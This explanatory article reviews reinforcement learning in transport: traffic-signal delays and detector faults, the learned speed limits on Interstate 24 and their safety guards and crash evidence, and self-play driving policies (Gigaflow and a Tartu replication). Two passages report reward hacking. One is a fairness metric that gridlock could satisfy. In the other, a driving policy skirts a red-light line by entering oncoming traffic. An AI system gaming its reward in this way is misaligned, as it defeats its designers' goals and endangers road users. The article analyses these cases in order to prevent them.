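Suppose 20 cars are waiting on a north–south road and 8 on an east–west road. Every 10 seconds, one car arrives on each road and a green light releases 5. All six pending actions give north–south the green, so by the time a new decision takes effect, the north–south queue will be gone and 14 cars will be waiting on the east–west road. An agent that looks ahead requests green for east–west immediately. An agent that responds to the current queues requests north–south three more times, when the queues are 20 and 8, 16 and 9, and 12 and 10, and switches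 when they reach 8 and 11. The nearly empty north–south road then gets 30 more seconds of green while the east–west queue grows to 17.

In the benchmark, two methods that predict the delayed state, Delayed-Q and PRLight, removed most of the loss, even though both assumed a delay of 20 seconds when the actual delay was as long as 60. Predicting over part of the delay was evidently much better than not predicting at all.

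Another method trained under the delay but still acted on the current queues, and it recovered much less. Training alone could not make up for the missing information, because the right action for the same queues depends on what is already pending. Random arrivals and errors that accumulate with each step limit prediction too, but over a minute or less, most of the cars that matter are already on the approach roads.

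### Bad detectors and the limits of domain randomization

Detector faults are common on real roads. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported nothing and the others missed 29% of their measurements on average. In the benchmark, a failed detector reports zero, just as a working detector does when the lane is empty.

One remedy, domain randomization, trains a policy across many randomly varied simulators so that it tolerates differences between them. Here each simulated hour had its own noise level, share of failed detectors and detection range. Four other remedies compress the readings into a form that such faults should not affect. The sixth, reconstruction, uses a neural network to estimate the correct readings from the faulty ones and passes the estimates to the policy. It left the smallest median loss of the six.

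The table gives average travel times in seconds for DQN and two controllers that do not learn, MaxPressure and fixed-time control. MaxPressure gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction, and fixed-time control uses no detectors. The rows show the range of outcomes, not a typical one.

| Network and fault | DQN, no fault | DQN, no remedy | Reconstruction | Domain randomization | MaxPressure | Fixed-time |
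|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 signal: moderate noise | 127 | 1,107 | 140 | 142 | 130 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal: 100-metre detection range | 127 | 2,333 | 127 | 139 | 123 | 183 |
| Tempe, 16 signals: 10-metre detection range | 82 | 866 | 514 | 403 | 507 | 133 |
| Tempe, 1 signal: each detector fails with 50% probability | 151 | 155 | 268 | 485 | 401 | 198 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal: moderate noise | 36 | 40 | 52 | 95 | 46 | 54 |
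| Hangzhou, 16 signals: moderate noise | 359 | 511 | 411 | 706 | 378 | 559 |

In Bullhead City, only 81 vehicles completed their trips through the junction in an hour when detection was limited to 100 metres, compared with about 1,370 with reconstruction. This failure was specific to one policy, not an inevitable effect of bad detectors. At the same junction, PressLight had a travel time of 132 seconds under the noise that raised DQN's to 1,107 seconds.

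A remedy for failing detectors can do harm, as it did at the Tempe junction. The failures added only 4 seconds to travel time under the untreated policy, while the best of the six remedies raised travel time to 233 seconds. Domain randomization had used failure rates of 10% to 30% in training, so a rate of 50% was outside the training range. A policy trained to treat every zero reading as a possible failure may also give green time to empty lanes. But at the Bullhead City junction, with the same failure rate, the best remedy cut travel time from 2,499 seconds to 284. An engineer could not have known in advance whether a remedy would help or harm.

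These individual figures are somewhat uncertain because each comes from a single training run. In Bullhead City, DQN's travel time was 168 seconds whether detectors failed with 5% or 20% probability, probably because the same ones failed both times. In Cologne, its travel time was slightly lower at a 70% failure rate than at 50%, so which detectors fail can evidently matter more than how many.

Domain randomization needs no data from the street, and it sometimes works very well. It cut travel time under PressLight from 2,251 seconds to 164 on a three-signal network in Bullhead City with a mixture of all three detector faults, and no other remedy did as well. But one policy must suit every variation it trained on, so it may suit none of them particularly well. In Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, this compromise hurt performance more than the noise did.

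Controllers that do not learn also provide a useful baseline for judging the remedies. In Tempe's 16-signal network with a 10-metre detection range, fixed-time control beat every learned controller by a wide margin. A city with poor detectors would gain more from repairing them, or from a good fixed-time plan, than from any of these learned policies.

### Refused phases, snow and hidden goals

Real signal controllers enforce minimum green times and fixed phase orders. In the three middle settings, rules from American signal plans prohibited about 43% of the switches that a simulator would allow. When a policy selected a prohibited switch, the controller kept the current phase. All the remedies reduced the loss, and they worked better still with a safety guard that chose the policy's highest-ranked permitted phase.

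Developers can also build the rules into the training simulator, so that a policy learns with them already in place. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes one such simulator, LemgoRL, which contains a logic unit for regulatory and safety requirements.

Performance lost to changes in driving was harder to recover reliably. In the snow setting, Al Rafi and colleagues reduced the vehicles' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared, so queues took much longer to start moving after the light turned green. Estimating the new driving parameters from SUMO data worked about as well as domain randomization, which used no such data. A method that adjusts simulated actions to reproduce the observed movements recovered almost none of the lost performance.

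For the reward gap, the researchers scored policies on goals that were absent from training, and revealed only a total score for each simulated hour. A method called reward inference trained several trial policies, each for a single goal, and used their scores to estimate how much weight each goal carried. It then retrained the controller with those weights. It was the only one of three methods to improve on the original policy, although it had the advantage of being able to keep that policy if it found nothing better. The other two generally did worse than making no change.

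The researchers also had to repair one of their own goals. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between the numbers of vehicles served on any two approaches with waiting traffic:

$$\phi_{\text{fair}} = \max_{i,j} |C_i - C_j|$$

The penalty is 40 if one approach has served 300 vehicles and another 260, but zero if the junction is gridlocked and nobody gets through. A policy could therefore score better by blocking the junction than by sharing it fairly, which is reward hacking. The researchers prevented this by also penalising waiting time, which becomes very large in gridlock.

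Across the four gaps, the most effective remedies tended to estimate what had changed, such as the state after a delay, the true detector reading or the weights of the goals. Training a policy to be insensitive to the change was usually less effective. However, domain randomization with a safety guard worked best for refused phases and did as well as parameter estimation for changed driving. Estimating the change is still a sensible starting point, because an accurate estimate lets the original policy work under conditions close to those it was trained on.

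### Trials on real streets

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a step between simulation and the street. Engineers connect a commercial signal controller to a simulator, so the policy's requests pass through the real device while the vehicles remain simulated. Such a test can reveal delays and refused phases, but not how real drivers behave. Al Rafi and colleagues note that such projects usually concern one site and test the whole system together, which makes it hard to tell which improvement helped.

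The best-documented street trials of learned signal control come from England. VivaCity, which makes camera-based traffic sensors, worked with Transport for Greater Manchester to control signals on the Manchester–Salford border using reinforcement learning. The agents trained in simulation before deployment, as the transport authority explained in CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go*. The system went from controlling three neighbouring junctions to controlling five at once along a main road, and it ran for long periods with automatic alerts instead of constant human monitoring.

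VivaCity reported that journey times through a junction fell by an average of 23%. An extract from its conference paper in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* puts the improvement over existing systems at "up to 30%". Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, says the 23% was the result at a single junction in Salford in 2021, after four years of trials at 15 junctions, so it is unclear whether the figure is typical. Neither organisation says how long the comparison lasted or how the previous system was set up, and VivaCity said independent evaluation was still to come.

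A later trial in Cambridge compared VivaCity's algorithm with a stronger baseline, MOVA, a conventional British system that uses detectors to decide when to end each green light. Engineers had recently recalibrated MOVA at the trial site. VivaCity says an outside evaluator made the comparison. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, the learned system managed vehicle congestion as well as MOVA did and brought "significant benefits for active travel", meaning walking and cycling.

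For drivers, the advantage disappeared when the conventional system was well tuned. Part of the Manchester gain may have come from replacing outdated timings, although the sites differ too much to establish this. Matching a good conventional system on a public road is still an achievement for a policy trained in simulation, but a much smaller one than the 34.4% advantage over actuated control in a simulator would suggest.

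The conventional adaptive systems SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timings across whole networks in response to detector data, have controlled city traffic for more than forty years. By comparison, there are very few published trials of learned signals with a stated baseline. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), most field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport have involved automated vehicles.

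Some similar-sounding results from real streets come from different methods. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run a busy junction since August 2025 and cut time spent in traffic by about 30%. The summary does not describe how the junction's signals worked before. The controller simulates the next movements of traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best of the permitted signal plans. This resembles the search in a game-playing program more than a learned policy, and the summary does not mention reinforcement learning.

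A fair comparison is difficult for any method because traffic conditions change from day to day. *An Offline Meta Black-box Optimization Framework for Adaptive Design* (2024) describes a trial of optimised timings, again without reinforcement learning, at 26 real signals. The researchers collected camera data for five weeks and compared traffic under the new timings with traffic in the most similar week of the same month. Traffic improved in most hours, but the chosen week may still have differed in weather, roadworks or events.

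If the average delay at a junction varies independently from one weekday to the next, with a standard deviation of 10%, then comparing two signal systems over five days each gives a standard error of 6.3%, larger than a real improvement of 5%. Reducing the standard error to 2% would take 50 weekdays under each system, or 20 weeks in total, preferably with the systems assigned to days at random. In a simulator, researchers can test both systems on exactly the same traffic and finish the comparison in an afternoon.

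## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained in a simulator began setting speed limits on Interstate 24, which carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Every 30 seconds, the policy sets a new limit for each of 67 overhead gantries, which are about half a mile apart along 17 miles of the road. Researchers at Vanderbilt University led its development for the state's transport department. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described the deployment soon after its launch. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated its first six months.

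The limits mainly warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. In the morning rush hour, traffic on I-24 repeatedly stops and starts, and a driver's speed can swing by more than 50 mph. Lower limits before a queue give drivers time to slow down, which could prevent rear-end collisions.

### From eight simulated gantries to 67 real ones

Each gantry has its own agent, and all the agents use the same policy. The gantries are numbered from the downstream end of the road, and the agent at gantry $i$ observes five numbers at time $t$. The first two are the average speed at its own gantry and the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the roadside radar. The next two are the same readings for the next gantry upstream. The fifth, $a_t^{i-1}$, is the speed limit planned for the next gantry downstream.

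No agent observes traffic more than about one gantry away. But the agents choose in order, starting downstream, so a low limit at one gantry can lead to a lower limit at the next. A warning can therefore spread several miles upstream within a single 30-second step.

The agent has five actions: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph. Its reward adds up three scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$R = w_1 \times \text{adaptability} + w_2 \times \text{safety} + w_3 \times \text{mobility}$$

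The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly towards a queue, and the mobility term rewards high limits when traffic allows them. If a queue begins at one gantry while traffic at another gantry half a mile upstream is still moving at 65 mph, the mobility term rewards a limit of 70 mph at the upstream gantry, while the safety term rewards a limit closer to 40. The weights on the terms determine which limit earns the higher total reward.

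Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on seven simulated miles of the westbound road, with eight gantries upstream of a busy on-ramp. In each two-hour run, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived during the first hour, which created a queue. Half as many arrived during the second hour, which let the queue shrink.

Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, because the researchers expected low compliance on the real road. The signs affect more than 5% of cars, since a car that obeys also slows the cars behind it. Low compliance limits how much a policy can improve traffic, but it should also make the policy easier to transfer from a simulator. If most drivers ignore the limits, the agent's choices barely change the traffic it observes next, so errors in simulating drivers' reactions matter less. Such errors should matter more at a traffic signal, where nearly everyone stops for a red light.

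The researchers next tested the policy in a simulation of all 17 westbound miles, with 34 gantries, several bottlenecks and various levels of driver compliance. They then used open-loop testing, in which the software receives live data from the road but does not control the signs. This stage normally lasts about a month before each release. The learned policy ran this way from 1 January to 8 March 2024, and the researchers used such tests to refine the rules around it. Open-loop testing exposes a policy to real sensor noise and congestion, but it cannot show how drivers react to the policy's limits because no driver sees them.

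The deployed policy does not appear to be learning from new data. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, describe training only in simulation. However, Castro and Barbour (2025) write in the state's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, that the system is "now learning" from real-world data.

### Action masking and the safety guards

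American road-sign standards allow the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next where the signs warn of slowing traffic. The safety term in the reward encourages this, but it can't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy makes its choice. For gantry $i$, the forbidden limits are

$$\{\, a : a > a_t^{i-1} + 10 \,\}$$

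If the gantry at a queue shows 30 mph, the next four gantries upstream can show at most 40, 50, 60 and 70. A driver approaching the queue sees the first reduced limit at least a mile and a half before the 30 mph sign. If the signs show 60, 50 and 40, a driver who keeps exactly to them covers the mile and a half in 111 seconds. The rule does not apply where traffic speeds up, so the limit can jump from 30 to 70 just beyond the queue.

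Suppose the policy gives the five limits, from 30 to 70, probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, and the next gantry downstream is due to post 40. Masking removes 60 and 70 and rescales the other probabilities to 17%, 33% and 50%. The researchers added the mask only after training, so the agents had to learn from the reward to lower the limits in steps. This avoids the problem Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned about, in which a policy learns to rely on its safeguard.

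Three safety guards can then change the chosen limit. The first, speed matching, exists because the state's traffic management centre requires limits close to actual traffic speeds, which are easier to explain to motorists. When the policy chooses 30, the guard instead posts the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10 or the downstream limit plus 10, whichever is lower. When the policy chooses 70 in dense traffic, the guard posts the rounded-up speed. The guard keeps all results between 30 and 70 and does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60.

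For example, if the policy chooses 30 mph where traffic is moving at 47 mph and the downstream limit is 50, the sign shows 50. If traffic is moving at 65 mph but the downstream limit is 30, the sign shows 40, which still warns drivers of the queue. The speed-matching requirement also rules out more ambitious strategies that use speed limits to break up stop-and-go waves.

Another guard enforces the maximum limit for each stretch of road. The maximum is usually 70 mph, but it is 65 or 55 at some gantries, and operators can lower it during roadworks. The agents do not observe these maximums, so the guard has to keep correcting them when they choose 70 where the maximum is lower.

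The last guard removes isolated high limits. A sequence of 30, 60, 50 in the direction of travel would encourage drivers to speed up and then slow down half a mile later. The two papers give different rules for replacing the 60. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses the minimum of the two neighbouring limits, which gives 30, 30, 50, and the 2025 paper uses the maximum, which gives 30, 50, 50. The minimum is more cautious but departs further from the policy's output. The team has released the deployed code, which should show which rule the signs use. The difference affects few limits, because this guard changed less than 1% of them over the whole day.

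### How often the policy really decides

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy runs without correction by a guard "up to 98% of the time." They counted about 34 million decisions between March and September 2024. The table shows the percentage of decisions that went through unchanged and the percentage that each guard corrected.

| Gantries and period | Policy unchanged | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Isolated high limit |
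|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound, all day | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| All westbound, peak | 78.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| All eastbound, all day | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| All eastbound, peak | 84.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Westbound with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Westbound with a 70 mph maximum, peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
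| Eastbound with a 70 mph maximum, peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The 98% applies only to gantries with a 70 mph maximum. Excluding the others is reasonable when judging the policy's skill, because posting 70 where the maximum is 65 is a harmless error that the guard always corrects. But the peak figures are more informative than the all-day figures, which include many hours of light traffic when choosing 70 is easy. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed more than one limit in eight, even counting only the gantries with a 70 mph maximum. Masked choices are also counted as the policy's own, so the figures do not show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

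Most of the peak corrections came from speed matching, meaning the policy chose 30 or 70 when a different speed suited the traffic. The deployed controller therefore combines a learned policy with hand-written rules, and the rules correct the policy most often when the road is busiest.

### Warnings compared with the old algorithm

Before the learned policy, a rule-based algorithm set limits that reflected the current speed of traffic. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the same traffic, which is the most direct evidence of what learning added. The learned policy controlled the signs, while the older algorithm calculated limits from the same radar readings without posting them. The data covered seven westbound gantries from 6 to 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024 and came from I-24 MOTION, a network of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles along about four miles of the road.

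The researchers used the camera data to reconstruct the speeds a car would have had in each lane. When a car dropped below 30 mph between two gantries, the warning was successful if the gantry it had just passed showed 30. A warning was false if the car never went below 40 mph before the next gantry.

| Algorithm and input | Slow traffic warned of | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
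| Learned, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned, camera speeds averaged across lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned, camera speeds for each lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The policy warned drivers in 88.6% of slow-traffic situations, and about 98% of its warnings were correct. The first figure is sometimes mistaken for the second. The policy missed 11.4% of situations, compared with 25.6% for the older algorithm, without a higher rate of false warnings. Some misses were less serious because a sign showing 40 or 50 counted as a miss even though it told drivers to slow down.

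The rule-based algorithm was at a slight disadvantage because the researchers evaluated it on traffic it had not influenced. This probably made little difference, since few drivers complied with the speed limits. A larger limitation is that the test covered only seven gantries in one direction, on mornings in one month.

The camera rows show how much performance the policy loses through partial observability. The policy receives radar data averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes, which hides short waves of slow traffic. More detailed speeds raised its success rate by more than five percentage points without retraining. The choice of data also affects the evaluation. The policy's success rate appeared to be 98.0% when the researchers judged it against the same coarse radar data it used as input.

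The learned policy also reacted faster to unexpected slowdowns. The researchers labelled 546 of them by hand from radar data recorded between January and June 2024. On average, the policy responded within a minute of the start of a slowdown, while the rule-based algorithm took 2.15 minutes. The traffic management centre's records came more than nine minutes after the start, but its staff were recording incidents rather than watching for slowdowns. Some staff now check nearby cameras for a crash when the signs change unexpectedly.

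### Whether learning reduced crashes

The most important claim for the public is that the system reduced crashes by 26%. It comes from comparing the year before the variable limits went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. Zhang and colleagues separated crashes by whether the nearest sign showed a reduced limit or the maximum at the time.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
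|---|---|---|---|
| With a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| With the maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total number of crashes hardly changed. The 26% matches the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, although comparing the two ratios gives 23.5%. The reasoning is that signs showing their maximum speed can't prevent crashes, so the 12% rise shows what would have happened everywhere without the system. Traffic grew by 6.6% between the two years, so some increase was likely. But the method assumes that crashes in slow traffic would have grown at the same rate as crashes in free-flowing traffic.

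The separation is also fragile. The earlier year had no variable limits, so the researchers ran its radar data through the algorithm to work out when the limits would have been lower. Differences between these calculations and the later sign records could produce the whole result if they moved about three crashes a month from one row to the other. Chance could also explain the 14% fall. The rates correspond to about 221 and 190 crashes a year, and if crashes occur independently, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, halved, and chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

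The 26% would not measure the effect of learning even if it were exact, because it combines data from two algorithms. The learned policy went live on 8 March 2024, so it controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the later year. Zhang and colleagues pooled the data to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

Castro and Barbour provide a better test by dividing the period after June 2023 into three phases. They compare each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years.

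| Phase | What controlled the limits | Primary crashes, earlier average | Primary crashes, this phase | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Variable signs, before the AI system | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | AI system with written rules | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
| March to December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

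The difference of 15 percentage points between the last two phases may not be due to learning. Crashes also fell by 18% in the first phase, which had no learned policy, and the results of the two phases without learning differ by more than 15 points. Season, traffic growth or the novelty of the signs could explain such differences. The larger fall in rear-end crashes under the learned policy is consistent with better warnings, but it is weak evidence by itself. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the same phase, a change too small to mean much.

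An earlier count also shows a large fall in crashes before the learned policy began. A presentation by I-24 MOTION (2023) gives 272 from 20 June to 20 August 2022 and 204 in the same period of 2023, a 25% reduction.

The evidence that the whole system reduced crashes is stronger than the evidence that learning did. Castro and Barbour also looked at two nearby motorways, I-65 south of Nashville and I-40 to the east. In the year from July 2023, crashes on these two roads were 13% above their earlier annual average, while crashes on I-24 were 2% below its own. If I-24 had followed the other two roads, it would have had about 2,045 crashes instead of 1,776. However, new signs that can close individual lanes went live at the same time as the variable limits, so they may account for some of the difference.

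Missing records make all these counts uncertain. The traffic management centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that I-24 MOTION's cameras detected over about five months, and the state's crash database contained 45%. Because the centre became slightly better at noticing crashes after the launch, comparisons that rely on its records may understate the improvement.

The state could have compared the algorithms more directly, but it did not want to turn off a system that might be helping drivers. It could have alternated the learned policy with the rule-based one, as ride-hailing companies do with dispatch policies, and drivers would still have had warnings throughout.

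### Costs, adaptation and changes since 2025

In a separate University of Tennessee evaluation, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) found smaller reductions in some kinds of crash. After the variable limits and lane signs went live, serious-injury crashes fell by 18.1%, rear-end crashes by 14.0% and crashes with only property damage by 3.8%. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, much less than the 50% that Zhang and colleagues found with a different method of identifying them.

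Gu and Han also found that peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suggest the system's cautious settings are the likely cause, although distance driven also grew by 10.3% westbound and 3% eastbound. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), which summarises their evaluation, the average westbound trip lengthened from 26 to 32.5 minutes and then stayed about the same.

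The two evaluations also differ on value for money. Castro and Barbour estimate $4.98 of benefits for each dollar spent, over 15 years at a discount rate of 3.1%, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13, over 10 years at 7%. Castro and Barbour value the yearly reduction in crashes at $29.8 million, compared with $10.1 million in Gu and Han. Of the $29.8 million, $13.2 million comes from preventing one fatal crash a year, based on a drop from about nine a year to eight.

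Neither ratio describes the learned policy. Castro and Barbour's ratio covers $74.5 million of spending, of which $5.8 million went to the AI system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless attributes both the 4.98 ratio and the 14% fall in crashes to the AI system.

Gu and Han warn that commuters may learn to ignore limits that nobody enforces, which would weaken the system. They recommend targeted or automated enforcement. If drivers did learn to ignore the limits, this would be an action-induced change, because they would be responding to the policy's own limits. Better enforcement would also change conditions, because it would raise compliance well above the 5% used in training.

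By its first anniversary in March 2025, the system had made 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* says the wider traffic system is operating but does not specify which algorithm sets the limits. The department scheduled two public meetings for September 2026 about its plans for new lanes on the road, according to *Interstate 24 Southeast Choice Lanes*.

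### A hundred automated cars on the same road

Before I-24 had variable speed limits, researchers tried to smooth its traffic by controlling some of the cars. The experiment, called CIRCLES, ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to I-24 MOTION's project timeline. A paper by Kathy Jang, listed on CSL@Vanderbilt's *Control Systems* page as "Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening", describes it as a field test with 100 automated vehicles.

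Stop-and-go waves often begin when one driver brakes slightly too hard. The next driver reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it moves back through traffic. A car that leaves a larger gap and changes speed gradually can absorb part of the wave before it reaches the cars behind. The learned policy controls the car's speed directly, so it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a sign. But 100 cars are a tiny share of I-24's daily traffic, so they can only affect the vehicles near them.

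Five days are also too few to detect a modest effect on the whole road because, as in short trials of traffic signals, weather and demand vary from day to day. I-24 MOTION's cameras let researchers avoid this problem by comparing vehicles close behind the automated cars with vehicles further away at the same time. The two groups may still differ, however, if the automated cars happened to be in calmer stretches of traffic.

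## Cars that learn to drive by self-play

The automated cars on I-24 controlled only their speed. In a city, a car also has to merge, turn across oncoming traffic and settle who goes first at a junction, and the right choice depends on what other drivers do. A simulator for training such a car therefore needs simulated drivers. Developers can replay recordings of real drivers, but the recorded drivers never react to the car being trained. They can also write rules for the simulated drivers, but the traffic is then predictable. Another option is self-play, the method behind AlphaZero. The policy being trained drives every vehicle, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does.

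### Gigaflow's simulated traffic

The most successful example is Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of simulated driving. Training took under ten days on eight graphics processors. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users who start at random places and head for random destinations.

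Gigaflow gives each agent a list of numbers instead of rendered images. The list describes nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, along with the position, size, direction and speed of the 20 nearest road users. It does not include where those road users are going. Every 0.3 seconds, the agent chooses one of 12 ways to change its forward and sideways acceleration.

Copies of a single policy might all drive alike, and the policy would then be unprepared for anyone different, as KataGo was. Gigaflow avoids this by randomising the rewards. Agents gain reward for reaching waypoints and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light, harsh acceleration and several other faults, but the weights differ from agent to agent. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, costs

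$$\alpha + 0.1\,|v|$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most careful driver loses 4 and the most reckless loses 1. Each agent receives its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to allow for aggressive drivers. The developers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

Although the policy never trained on recordings of human driving, it acquired a good deal of human knowledge through its reward, which specifies lanes, the direction of travel and red lights.

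During training, red lights are kept unrealistically short, at 10 seconds or less, because an agent that discounts future rewards has a reason not to wait. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything afterwards by 3% and a 60-second wait reduces it by 18%. If an agent expects rewards worth 6 beyond the light, it loses 0.2 by waiting 10 seconds and 1.1 by waiting 60. The penalty for crossing on red is at most 1, so at a long light the agent would do better to drive through. With short lights it learns to stop, and it also stops at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

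Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns very little from it. Training therefore skips the roughly 80% of simulated steps whose outcomes were close to the policy's value estimates. Even so, the policy mastered many difficult manoeuvres, such as merging three streams of traffic at a road closure without traffic lights, only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km.

### Benchmark scores and three million kilometres

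Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier program on each. It scored 93 out of 100 on the standard test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator with staged hazards, where a hand-written expert program scored 90. On nuPlan, which consists of short scenes based on recordings from four cities, it scored 93.8 and the best earlier program scored 92.2.

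The third benchmark, Waymax, uses scenes recorded by the driverless-taxi company Waymo. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The developers reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, vehicles or pedestrians already overlapped when the scene began, or a simulated car swerved into the policy's car.

These results are strong evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads and traffic, but weaker evidence that it can drive among people. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes start from recorded positions, after which a rule-based program drives the other vehicles, mainly by keeping a safe gap to whatever is ahead.

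In the best-known result, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The simulated count is stricter in that it includes every contact and every departure from the road, however slight, but the test was much easier in other ways. The same policy drove all 50 cars in each world, with its reward weights set for caution, so the figure measures how safely cautious copies of the policy drive among one another. The developers had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights and added a 10 cm margin to each side of the vehicles.

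### An attempt to repeat it for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set out to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of 436 km of the city's lanes. The Deep Sets policy resembles Gigaflow's network but adds memory. The Transformer policy uses the type of network behind modern language models.

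| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Simulated experience | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Training maps | altered CARLA maps | Tartu | Tartu |
| Score on CARLA's test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Average share of route completed | 97% | 56% | 84% |

The systems differ in too many ways to identify a single cause from the table. Network size may matter less than it appears to, because larger networks did little better in the Tartu team's early experiments. The maps probably matter, since Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's roads, while the Tartu policies had never encountered some of CARLA's tight turns and sometimes stopped halfway round them.

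The Transformer policy, which scored 29, lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and leaving the planned route rather than by crashing. Over three CARLA benchmarks, with three runs of each route, it was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, a record broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. Training penalized an agent if any part of the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The policy had correctly learned the training rule, which did not cover that case.

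The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and continue through the red light without a penalty. On a real street this would be far more dangerous than just running the light, because the car would also be facing oncoming traffic. An extra penalty for being inside the junction on red should prevent this. Gigaflow had hardly any such violations with what appears to be almost the same reward, and the Tartu team could not explain why.

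The car violated stop signs because the researchers gave it no reward for stopping at them, since the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Of 117 violations, 62% occurred when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the line. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

The reward also included nothing specific to pedestrians beyond the general penalty for hitting things. The Transformer policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrians were instead made to walk across on a fixed path, the car stopped for them in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Passing behind someone avoids the collision penalty, but few pedestrians would regard it as giving way.

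### Why the cars may agree on the wrong rule

Sisask and colleagues tested right of way with 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line requiring its driver to give way. The cars never collided, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the scenes, the opposite of what the line requires. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

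A small game shows how cars can avoid each other so reliably while ignoring the rule. Each car either goes or yields. The first number in each cell is the main-road car's reward and the second is the side-road car's.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Main-road car yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

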